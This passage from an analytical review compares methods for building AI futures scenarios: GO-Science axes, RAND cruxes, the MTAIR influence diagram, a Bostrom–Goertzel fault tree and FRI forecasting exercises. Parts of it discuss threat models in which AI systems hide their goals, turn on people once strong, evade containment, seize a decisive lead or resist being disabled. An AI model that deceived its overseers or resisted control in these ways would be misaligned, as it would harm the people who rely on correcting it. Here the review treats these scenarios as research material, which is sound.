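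GO-Science's experts helped identify the uncertainties and voted on the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations recruited 20 experts, deliberately leaving out people with direct industry affiliations, and asked them to comment on drafts. Neither team measured how far its experts disagreed, but in one case an objection changed the structure of the Centre's scenarios. The Centre's staff had assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some feedback suggested a long, tense stand-off instead, so the staff wrote both endings. This branch is close to a crux-based axis, although it came from comments on a draft and nobody recorded how many experts took each side.

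### Futures that disappear

Five axes with two ends each allow 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The GO-Science team checked each outcome against every outcome on the other axes, which makes 40 pairs, and struck out combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. That left 13. The experts then voted to help choose a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". GO-Science describes the vote without giving the counts. It scored the five finished scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis, where 5 means most open, safest, most capable, most cooperative and most used. The two scenarios with open access come first here:

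| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The access and safety columns are closely correlated. Both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. A civil servant who tested a ban on open models against this set would find unsafe AI only in the scenarios where open models had spread, and might conclude that openness was the cause. The set can't support that conclusion because it has no scenarios that combine open access with high safety or controlled access with low safety.

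No scenario in the set scores above 3 for cooperation. This is partly deliberate. The team left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies, and it avoided scenarios that were largely benign. This makes sense for stress-testing, but the set can't be used to show the benefits of a policy that would work only if countries cooperated closely.

The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no statements, which give 512 possible combinations. Its staff excluded some of these, such as an arms race in a world where AI has not automated AI research. The Centre gives four examples of these exclusions, which together would leave 210 combinations. The staff then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, using their judgement about which variations would matter to a policymaker. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025)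 presents the final five scenarios, some with alternative endings.

One of the four excluded scenarios was a world with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. The staff say they left it out to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". This scenario is therefore missing from both sets. Because two separate teams linked open models with harm, a reader could easily mistake the link for a finding.

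*Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025), a short summary of the think tank's work, reduces the scenarios' nine parameters to a two-by-two grid based on the pace of AI progress and how widely the power to develop AI is distributed.

### Revising the axes

The 2023 axes were meant to cover the period to 2030, and GO-Science revised them after three years. It produced *AI Scenarios 2030* with the AI Security Institute and the UK's science and technology ministry, and published it in June 2026. The team reviewed the five critical uncertainties, decided that they still captured the main ones, and made some small changes in response to peer review. The most important change was to separate job losses from adoption, which distinguished AI's effect on employment from how widely people use it and brought the number of axes to six.

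The definitions of the axes' ends changed much more than the headings did. In 2023, the low end of capability was a system limited to "call and response" with human oversight. By 2026, GO-Science described AI as having developed from passive chatbots into agents that could plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention, so the 2023 low end was out of date four years before the scenarios' end date. At the new low end, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones. GO-Science notes that even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than today's.

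Three years of data resolved part of the uncertainty behind the GO-Science axes, even though GO-Science says scenarios are needed because uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data. This supports the assumption, made by people who look for cruxes, that evidence can settle at least some disputes.

The 2026 revision added a scenario that is both closed and unsafe, which the 2023 set lacked. In "Take-Off", the United States controls access to the leading systems, and those systems hide their goals and resist control. However, the revised set no longer has a scenario in which AI is very capable but little used. The 2023 set had "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. The 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable systems will be more widely adopted, and GO-Science lists the possibility of capable but little-used AI among the limitations.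 The 2023 set is therefore more useful to a civil servant planning for a long delay between invention and adoption.

The office says it used the same methodology both times. But it describes the elimination and the vote only for the 2023 set, and it does not explain how the 64 combinations of six axes became five scenarios. Capability has in effect become the main axis, because the office sorts the five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and lets the other axes vary within those three groups.

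### Cruxes found by reading

Formal scenario work began at the RAND Corporation. In RAND's April 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues start from three cruxes that they believe explain why experts differ about when AGI will arrive.

They found the three by reading public literature and collected no data of their own. The lead researcher wrote outlines based on his knowledge of the field, large language models turned them into draft syntheses, and the team checked, corrected and revised the drafts. The researchers describe the prose as "primarily machine-generated" and call the result a structured synthesis, not a systematic review. They did not ask a panel which questions its members disagreed on, or estimate how much an answer would change anyone's forecast. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis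 in one direction, but they note that different models may share blind spots. The models could plausibly miss a dispute that few people have written about.

The capability crux is whether more computing power and data will be enough for current methods to reach AGI. Those who think so point out that performance has improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of scale. Others think current systems lack something basic, such as a model of how the world works, and some doubt that these systems could invent their own replacements. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. The test is whether the resulting models do well on unfamiliar tasks and long chains of reasoning, since both sides expect scores on standard benchmarks to keep rising. Designing tests that distinguish real generalisation from clever pattern-matching is an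 unsolved problem.

The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. One side expects very capable systems to solve their own deployment problems and competition to force firms to adopt them. The other expects regulation, liability, public opposition and the slow work of reorganising companies to delay adoption, as happened with electricity. The evidence is hard to interpret. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but in a randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this crux can be settled gradually, because weak economic effects today fit both slow adoption and the early stage of a large change.

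Experts hold three positions on takeoff. Some expect rapid but continuous improvement after human-level AI, visible to outsiders over years. Others expect AI systems that automate AI research to compress years of progress into weeks or months, possibly before anyone outside the laboratory notices. A third group thinks shortages of hardware, data or ideas could keep the most capable systems a decade or more away even after AI can do all AI research. The share of AI research done by AI systems would be the most direct evidence, but AI companies own most of the useful data.

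An axis needs a signpost, meaning evidence of which end the world is moving toward, as well as a dispute among experts. Planners could track capability with better tests, and takeoff if the companies shared their records, but the figures now available on diffusion would look much the same at either end of that axis.

Sarma and colleagues combine the three cruxes into three archetypes of forecaster, one of which they split in two:

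| Archetype | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods are enough, with small improvements | Probably fast | Shortened by AI doing AI research | AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates (nearer end) | Scaling helps, but needs targeted new ideas | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates (sceptical end) | Deep learning hits fundamental limits | Not stated | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
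| Economic sceptics | May advance quickly | Slow | May happen in laboratories without reaching the economy | Economic change in the 2040s or later |

The last column mixes two different events, which reveals a problem with the cruxes. Sarma and colleagues define a crux as an empirical question whose answers lead to different timeline estimates. The capability question fits that definition. The diffusion question assumes that AGI has already arrived, so its answer can change only the date of what follows. Takeoff, as they phrase it, also begins at human-level AI, although a belief that AI will speed up AI research could lead someone to expect AGI sooner. The three cruxes therefore bear on at least two ultimate questions, and a team that wanted to score them would have to choose one.

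The archetypes also show why three cruxes don't always make three good axes. Two positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff give 12 combinations, but the table uses at most four. People at the sceptical end think the question of takeoff doesn't arise until someone finds a new method, so they would consider some boxes meaningless in a grid that crossed capability with takeoff.

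However, the archetypes lead to different advice. If the scaling maximalists are right, Sarma and colleagues recommend urgent spending on safety and preparation for rapid change, whereas the sceptical end of the paradigm shift camp implies avoiding the costs of over-preparing. That is a reasonable argument that the capability crux matters to governments. But they derived the advice from each position and did not test whether a particular agency would choose differently.

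### Which dimensions recur

In October 2025, RAND also published a set of dimensions for comparing AGI futures, by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury. Sarma and colleagues describe this set as complementary to their own work. It takes a date for AGI as given and classifies what might follow, using dimensions such as the centralisation of ownership, the primacy of governance and the speed of takeoff. The table below shows those three dimensions beside the other lists.

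| Dimension | GO-Science, 2023 | GO-Science, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Chessen and Chowdhury, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | Axis | Axis | Useful agents; automated AI research | Crux | Not named |
| Who owns or can use leading models | Axis | Axis | Clear front-runner; open-weight models | No | Dimension |
| Safety and misuse | Axis | Axis | Alignment; guardrails | No | Not named |
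| How fast use spreads | Axis | Axis | Considered and dropped | Crux | Not named |
| Job losses | Part of use | Axis | Considered and dropped | No | Not named |
| Relations between states, and governance | Axis | Axis | US lead; US–China rivalry; safety treaty | No | Dimension |
| Speed of takeoff | Part of capability | Part of capability | Considered and dropped | Crux | Dimension |

Capability is on every list except the one that begins after AGI has arrived, and only the list of cruxes omits ownership. Safety and job losses appear only where a group chose the dimensions for a policy audience. Takeoff is listed separately only in the two RAND publications. The 2023 GO-Science set included it in the top end of capability, where AGI and self-improvement are paired, so the set couldn't represent the view that human-level AI will arrive and then improve slowly.

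The overlaps are weak evidence because the teams knew one another's work and sometimes advised one another. The Centre for Future Generations says that the GO-Science scenarios, which came out during its own project, further validated its choice of method. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was on the Centre's expert panel, and Sarma and colleagues thank him for his comments.

The differences are hard to interpret too. A case report has no comparison group, so nobody can tell which axes GO-Science's 70 experts would have produced if the office had asked them for conditional forecasts instead of a vote. The office says that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios. That is evidence of demand, but the departments might have used a different set just as willingly. RAND's list doesn't resolve this, because its cruxes are what a few researchers judged to divide the field,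 while GO-Science's axes are what a larger group judged to be important and uncertain. Neither group measured disagreement or effect.

The choice of ultimate question may account for more of the difference than the method does. Safety is probably missing from RAND's cruxes because the researchers were explaining disagreements about when AI systems will match human abilities, and whether those systems can be made safe has little bearing on that. If the researchers had asked about catastrophe, they would probably have included safety, since the worried forecasters in the FRI study thought that solving alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

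## Maps of the argument: the MTAIR influence diagram and its relatives

A list of cruxes leaves out how the answers depend on one another. For example, the capability sceptics in RAND's report see no point yet in asking about takeoff. Argument maps show these links by drawing each disputed question as a box, with arrows to the other questions its answer affects. Researchers who worry about AI have drawn several such maps, and a scenario team could look for axes in them.

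### Fifteen questions about alignment

Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (2019) is a diagram of 15 disputed questions, with notes on each. They include whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, and whether today's machine learning methods will reach human-level ability without fundamental changes. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead from the questions to ways AI might fail and to approaches safety researchers might take.

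Someone who expects a goal-directed AGI has reason to fear that it will hide its faults until nobody can stop it, and so would want something close to mathematical proof of safety before anyone switched it on. Someone who expects a collection of specialised AI services can plan to correct mistakes as they appear. The diagram therefore connects a disagreement about the future to a choice that researchers face now. This is closer to decision value than to VOI, although Cottier and Shah attached no numbers to the diagram.

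They chose the questions themselves. They left out premises they thought AI safety researchers already accepted, and worked out their selection rule only in hindsight. An idea had to concern AI systems working against humans and be explained well enough for the two of them to find it plausible. A popular view that they found implausible would therefore be missing, even if it divided the field.

Comments under the post raise two more problems. One reader noticed that nearly every question in the diagram was technical, with nothing on people misusing AI or on whether developers would fix safety problems properly instead of patching them. The reply agreed that the behaviour of developers looked like "a real crux". GO-Science's axes for access and cooperation could not have come from a diagram with that scope. Another reader asked why a particular arrow was there. The author who replied was no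 longer certain, and had left out another plausible arrow because the link was too weak to justify the clutter. The number of arrows on such a diagram therefore depends partly on decisions about layout.

### How to read the MTAIR diagram

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to extend Cottier and Shah's diagram into a working model. "Transformative" means likely to change society in large and hard-to-reverse ways. David Manheim introduced the project's series of eight posts in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed. Manheim led the team with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander, and Cottier joined it. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year.

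The result is an influence diagram, a graph of uncertain quantities and decisions in which arrows show which ones influence others. The team drew it in Analytica, a program for building decision models visually. Ovals and rounded boxes represent variables, such as disputed claims. Boxes with thick outlines are modules, which open to show smaller diagrams. Small squares combine several claims with "and", "or" or "not".

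An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change your estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. For example, an arrow runs from the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed to build it. Someone who expects HLMI soon should conclude that few breakthroughs remain, but delaying HLMI would not create more of them. So a planner can't assume from an arrow alone that changing A would change B.

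The diagram has six main parts:

- The analogies module collects evidence on how hard it is to make an intelligent system more intelligent. The evidence comes from human evolution, the brain, cultural history, machine learning and the longer history of AI. It also includes general views on whether intelligence is one thing that can be scaled up.
- The module on paths to HLMI covers when HLMI might arrive and by which route. Two possible routes are improved versions of today's systems and whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain.
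- The takeoff module covers how abruptly AI capabilities and the economy grow around and after HLMI.
- The module on learned optimisation covers the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own. Natural selection did something similar when it favoured reproduction and produced humans, who also pursue pleasure that has nothing to do with reproducing.
- The safety module covers whether particular research programmes would make HLMI safer.
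- The failure module covers two kinds of disaster. In one, a single system or coalition gains enough of a lead to dominate the world. In the other, people lose control gradually.

### From human evolution to catastrophe

One chain of arrows runs through the analogies, takeoff and failure modules. It starts with whether our ancestors became much more intelligent without a huge increase in natural selection for intelligence. If they did, improvements probably didn't get much harder as brains approached the human level, and AI developers might find the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, interprets human evolution this way, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more continuous progress, does not.

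Here the MTAIR team separated the question of whether the claim about evolution is true from the question of how much we could infer from it about AI. To handle the second, they used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies a forecaster's odds that improvements are easy by how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if they were easy than if they were hard. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds and thinks the evidence from evolution is 1.5 times as likely if improvements are easy as if they are hard. The odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. If the evidence from the brain has the same ratio, the odds become 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent.

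That second multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known. They probably overlap, because the human brain is a product of human evolution. If they were the same fact described twice, the forecaster should have stopped at 60 per cent.

The next arrows are in the takeoff module, which Martin and Eth (2021) describe in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. If improvements are easy near the human level, HLMI probably needs few further breakthroughs. They define "few" as at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine smaller advances. They also assume that the remaining breakthroughs are about equal in size, so the last of two would supply half of what is missing and make AI capabilities jump, while the last of fifty would add little.

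A jump would probably give one project HLMI before anyone else. That project's system, or the coalition running it, might then gain a decisive lead, and if the system is misaligned, the chain ends in an existential catastrophe. Cottier and Shah point out that a jump also increases the risk whoever gets there first, because it leaves less time to notice mistakes and correct course.

Two people can therefore disagree about how likely a catastrophe is because they disagree about prehistoric brains. A scenario team that asked only for their estimates wouldn't discover this.

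### The missing probabilities

The team built the structure from a literature review, their own understanding and feedback from outside researchers, with different members writing different modules. They then planned to collect probabilities from experts, let users substitute their own, and run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw thousands of random combinations of answers and count how often each outcome follows. They hoped to use the finished model to compare decisions, for instance by checking how the benefit of a safety programme would change if hardware improved faster.

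The MTAIR project didn't start by asking for probabilities because experts disagree about what the terms mean. There is little point in asking when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive if some respondents reject the concept. Also, hardly anyone knows the term "learned optimisation" unless they already worry about it, so a survey of people who know it would be biased.

The MTAIR team designed a card-sorting exercise borrowed from anthropology. Participants group cards with AI safety terms however they find useful, explain their choices and add cards for anything missing. This would have addressed the objection that the people who draw the map choose its nodes. But by the time of the 2021 posts the team had tried the exercise only among themselves and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. Englander wrote in a forum comment, apparently about MTAIR, that the team had not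 done much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes software that can take in probability estimates, which falls short of collecting them.

Other people could in principle fill in the numbers, but the free version of Analytica can edit only small models, so changing the whole diagram requires an expensive licence.

### Reading an axis off the takeoff module

The takeoff module is the best place to look for axes because Martin and Eth record how different camps would answer its main questions. The module has four outputs. The first is whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. The second is whether there is a discontinuity, a sudden large jump in capability around HLMI from some other cause. The third is takeoff speed, meaning how fast the economy then grows, and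 the fourth is whether many comparable systems share HLMI's capabilities or a few hold most of them. The third column below gives the answers of Robin Hanson, an economist who has debated takeoff with Yudkowsky.

| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takeoff speed | Growth keeps accelerating, with no significant doublings on the way | Growth keeps accelerating, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Economy doubles in weeks to months | Economy doubles in years or longer |
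| Capabilities widely shared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The team inferred these answers from each person's public statements, and the sceptic represents a general position rather than a particular person. The table is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than a panel's forecasts would be.

Discontinuity and sharing would be a poor pair of axes to take from this table. Everyone who expects a jump expects concentration, and everyone who doesn't expects sharing, so two of the four boxes would have no supporters. In the diagram, a jump leaves one project in front, which explains the pattern. Intelligence explosion and sharing work better, because Yudkowsky, Christiano and the two who reject an explosion fall into three different boxes. The fourth box, with no explosion and concentrated capabilities, has no supporter in the table, but the map includes a way to reach it. If the fixed costs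 of building HLMI are very high, few projects can afford to compete, however gradual progress is. A team that drew its scenarios only from the positions of well-known people would have missed this possibility.

This pair of axes still puts Hanson and the sceptic in the same box, although Hanson expects the economy to double within months and the sceptic expects that to take years. A finance ministry would want to distinguish them, and might choose takeoff speed as an axis instead.

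The outputs are conclusions, though, and a team might prefer an axis closer to the cause of the dispute. Three ways of looking for one on the map lead to different axes.

Choosing an axis by counting arrows in the diagram would favour the type of HLMI. It affects the chance of a jump through four factors: how many breakthroughs remain, whether the last step is a "missing gear" that suddenly makes everything else work, whether a system with nearly enough computing power has nearly the same abilities, and whether the first HLMI overshoots the human level. It also affects sharing, through fixed costs and how easily AI systems can trade knowledge and code. But the table doesn't divide people by the type they expect, and the possible types don't fall on a scale between two extremes.

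The difficulty of improving intelligence would make a good axis because the camps disagree about it. The MTAIR team found that many accounts of takeoff depend mainly on whether improvements are hard near the human level and whether they become much harder beyond it. If they don't become much harder, an intelligence explosion is possible, provided that intelligence has no low ceiling and that progress depends more on thinking than on slow physical experiments. Even without an explosion, the difficulty of further improvements affects how fast the economy grows. The ends of the axis could be "improvements stay within reach" and "improvements become exponentially harder".

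No government can change how hard intelligence is to improve, but one could influence how widely AI development is shared, by subsidising computing power for smaller developers or putting most of its country's research into one project. Martin and Eth leave the single project to another module. For a government with that much influence, concentration is a policy to test in each scenario rather than an axis. A small country or a charity can't control concentration, so for them it is a real uncertainty. An axis is most useful to a planner who can't choose which end will happen but would act differently at each, and the map doesn't show who the planner is.

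### Two experts in one fault tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) did attach numbers to a map, though a much smaller one. It models a published disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The model is adapted from Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which combined influence diagrams with a fault tree. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), traces fault trees to the nuclear industry, where engineers use them to work backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it.

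Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about three things that matter for the risk:

- Bostrom thinks a dangerous AI might cooperate while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. Goertzel thinks it would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them.
- Bostrom thinks it is very hard to give an AI values that people would endorse. Goertzel thinks it is harder than teaching an AI most other concepts, but not extraordinarily hard.
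- Bostrom thinks an AI would protect whatever goals it has, because its future self could then pursue them. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds might converge on shared values such as joy, growth and choice.

The tree has six events, and catastrophe requires all of them, so the model multiplies their probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the three events that weren't in dispute to 1. They estimated the rest from their own reading of each man's arguments:

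| Event | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

Because the model multiplies probabilities, the last ratio is the product of the others. On a logarithmic scale, whether people can give an AI safe goals accounts for about 50 per cent of the gap, whether the AI would reform itself for 39 per cent, and containment for 11 per cent. A team choosing one axis to represent the dispute would therefore choose the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals. Setting three events to 1 inflates both estimates of catastrophe, but it doesn't affect this ranking if the two men agree about those events.

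Baum and colleagues say they made the probability estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Goertzel commented on a draft, but neither man supplied them.

The model's risk estimate also depends on how the answers to different questions are linked. Baum and colleagues combined the two experts by weighting them separately on each question, and equal weights gave a 26 per cent risk. This assumes that if Bostrom is right about one question, he is no more likely to be right about the others. An observer who thought that one of the two was right about everything, with equal chances for each, would average 0.51 and 0.10 and get 31 per cent from the same answers.

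Baum and colleagues then used the model to examine how strictly to confine an AI, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. Stricter confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it also limits the AI's contact with people, so the AI might learn less about human values. Bostrom has favoured a single isolated project, while Goertzel has argued for an open one.

With Baum and colleagues' own weights, containment fails with probability 0.51 and people fail to give the AI safe goals with probability 0.55. Strict confinement that reduced the first probability to 0.40 would lower the overall risk only if the second stayed below about 0.70, since 0.40 × 0.70 and 0.51 × 0.55 are both about 0.28. The researchers didn't estimate how much confinement would change either probability.

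Whether an AI would reform its own values does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies the risk equally with and without confinement. It accounts for 39 per cent of the two men's disagreement but has no decision value here, unless confinement affects how an AI's values develop. Scenarios for a laboratory choosing a confinement policy could leave it out.

### Maps for early warning

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, used maps to find signposts. Their method is to list the milestones on the way to some major AI development, draw arrows showing which milestones make others possible, and pick out the most important ones, which they call canaries. A canary either has many outgoing arrows or is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important.

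As a trial, they used interviews in which 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience named the main limits of machine learning. They turned these limits into milestones towards HLMI and found three candidate canaries. The first was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which they thought would let a system learn continually and update old interpretations. The other two were the ability to represent inputs as separate abstract parts and the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

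The experts supplied the limits, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves. They describe the map as far from definitive and warn that a newly discovered link could turn a different milestone into a canary. In a full version of the method, experts would draw maps individually or together, discuss them and vote if they couldn't agree, to produce a shared map of links that most people accept. A shared map suits monitoring, but it discards the disagreements needed to find cruxes, such as two experts drawing an arrow in opposite directions. A team could collect the individual maps before the discussion and use their differences to choose axes, then use the shared map to choose signposts.

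Cremer and Whittlestone think an imperfect map is better than none because officials will otherwise rely on individual scholars' guesses. They also point out that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

### Maps drawn by language models

MTAIR took a team of researchers more than a year, a long time for a scenario exercise. Valentin Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, which uses language models to extract maps like MTAIR's from text. The system produces a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that point to it. The AMTAIR *Research Proposal* also included a plan to connect the networks to live forecasting data so that the estimates could change with events.

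Meyer's main test case was a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. Meyer chose it because Carlsmith breaks his argument into premises, gives each a probability and explains his reasons. Meyer reports that AMTAIR recovered both the structure and the numbers. Two helpers also extracted the arguments of Carlsmith's report and one other paper by hand, and they agreed on the structure but varied in the probabilities.

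That result is encouraging for finding candidate axes but discouraging for ranking them. It also comes from a favourable case, since few people who write about AI risk state their premises and probabilities as clearly as Carlsmith. If a program works best on texts with numbered premises, a map that combines many texts will overrepresent people who write that way. Meyer argues that errors can still be informative, because they often expose ambiguities that human readers overlook.

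A team could extract a map from each of 20 authors and compare them, which would show disagreements over structure as well as probabilities. A language model would also have to match claims that the authors word differently, and a mistake would create or hide a crux. A second model might help as a checker. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) describes using one model to draft a causal graph and another, from a different company, to look for inconsistencies and missing causes. The paper calls the two models independent, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as RAND's researchers noted about their own synthesis of cruxes.

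### Structure without numbers

Maps are useful mainly because they make visible any assumptions about which variables depend on each other. In GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, open access to AI models always came with poor safety, and nobody had to state or defend that link. A map would show the link as an arrow from access to safety, and a critic could ask for the evidence. A map can also stop a team from crossing two axes that are really one, as with discontinuity and sharing.

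But a map's structure can be as slanted as a workshop's list. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article that turns Carlsmith's report into an interactive model, includes a discussion in which participants argued that the structure leans towards optimism. Carlsmith's catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so humanity survives if any one fails. If there are six premises, each with an 80 per cent probability, the risk is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. A pessimist could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the risk is 74 per cent. The participants wanted a balance between the two structures. Baum and colleagues' tree leans the same way as Carlsmith's, since catastrophe requires all six of its events.

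Probabilities matter even more for ranking. When the probability of claim A changes, the probability of the next claim, B, changes by that amount multiplied by the strength of the arrow between them, which is P(B|A) − P(B|not A). Suppose a node is four arrows from catastrophe along each of three separate paths, and every arrow has a strength of 0.5. Each path passes on a sixteenth of any change, so the three together pass on about 19 per cent. A node with a single arrow of strength 0.5 to catastrophe passes on 50 per cent. Someone who ranked the nodes by counting paths would therefore choose the less informative one as an axis.

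Larger, more detailed maps are harder to fill in. Baum and colleagues could supply six estimates in an afternoon, whereas MTAIR needed experts to agree on what its nodes meant before they could estimate anything. The field hasn't solved this problem. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, researchers who study catastrophic AI risk still typically express uncertainty through narrative or sets of scenarios and rarely through explicit probabilities. FRI's conditional trees can ask forecasters for probabilities along a branching set of questions because they include far fewer links.

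## Forecasting exercises that search for cruxes

The MTAIR diagram has a detailed structure but no probabilities. Researchers at FRI have twice started instead from a loose list of questions, asked people for probabilities on them, and ranked the questions by the answers. In the first exercise, an adversarial collaboration, people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find what would change their minds. In the second, the researchers interviewed experts to build conditional trees, short branching chains of questions leading to a larger one. A scenario team could take its axes directly from either ranking.

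### Eight weeks of argument

The adversarial collaboration followed FRI's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of long-run threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's estimates. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the arguments, and others that too few of the specialists knew machine learning.

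For the follow-up in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants, but nobody with a view in between. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the team expected them to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent.

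The sceptics began with background reading on AI risk. Both groups then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The search for cruxes ran in three stages:

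1. **Collect ideas.** Participants and staff came up with about 250, and the staff also considered some from the conditional-tree interviews.
2. **Make quick forecasts.** Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 promising ideas into precise questions, nearly all due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these "flash" forecasts, of which there were 33 in all.
3. **Look harder at a few.** Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions and wrote out their reasons.

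The staff used judgement to choose which ideas went forward, as a workshop would, so they could have dropped a good crux before anyone scored it.

The two groups finished almost as far apart as they began. These are their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
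| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that the group moved in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. That political response would probably have happened without the study.

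Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, although some participants still felt misunderstood. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptical group's was 1 per cent.

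Small shifts in belief may be common in this kind of project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars asked said such work had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs, 24 per cent said it had not, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. The comparison is loose, because some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants mostly exchanged arguments. The Wharton faculty page of Philip Eyrikson Tetlock, one of the FRI researchers, lists a peer-reviewed version of FRI's project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

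### What each camp wanted to know

The table shows some of the questions with each group's median answers. "Chance" is the probability of a yes answer. VOI is the expected change in a participant's belief, given in millionths because the sceptics' scores are so small. POM is VOI as a share of the participant's maximum.

| Question (due by 2030 unless stated) | Sceptics: chance | VOI | POM | Concerned: chance | VOI | POM |
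|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 160 | 1.15% | 30% | 310 | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 7.2 | 0.45% | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| An AI acting on its own heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 3.4 | 0.03% | 2% | 110 | 0.09% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 1.7 | 0.04% | 30% | 770 | 0.38% |
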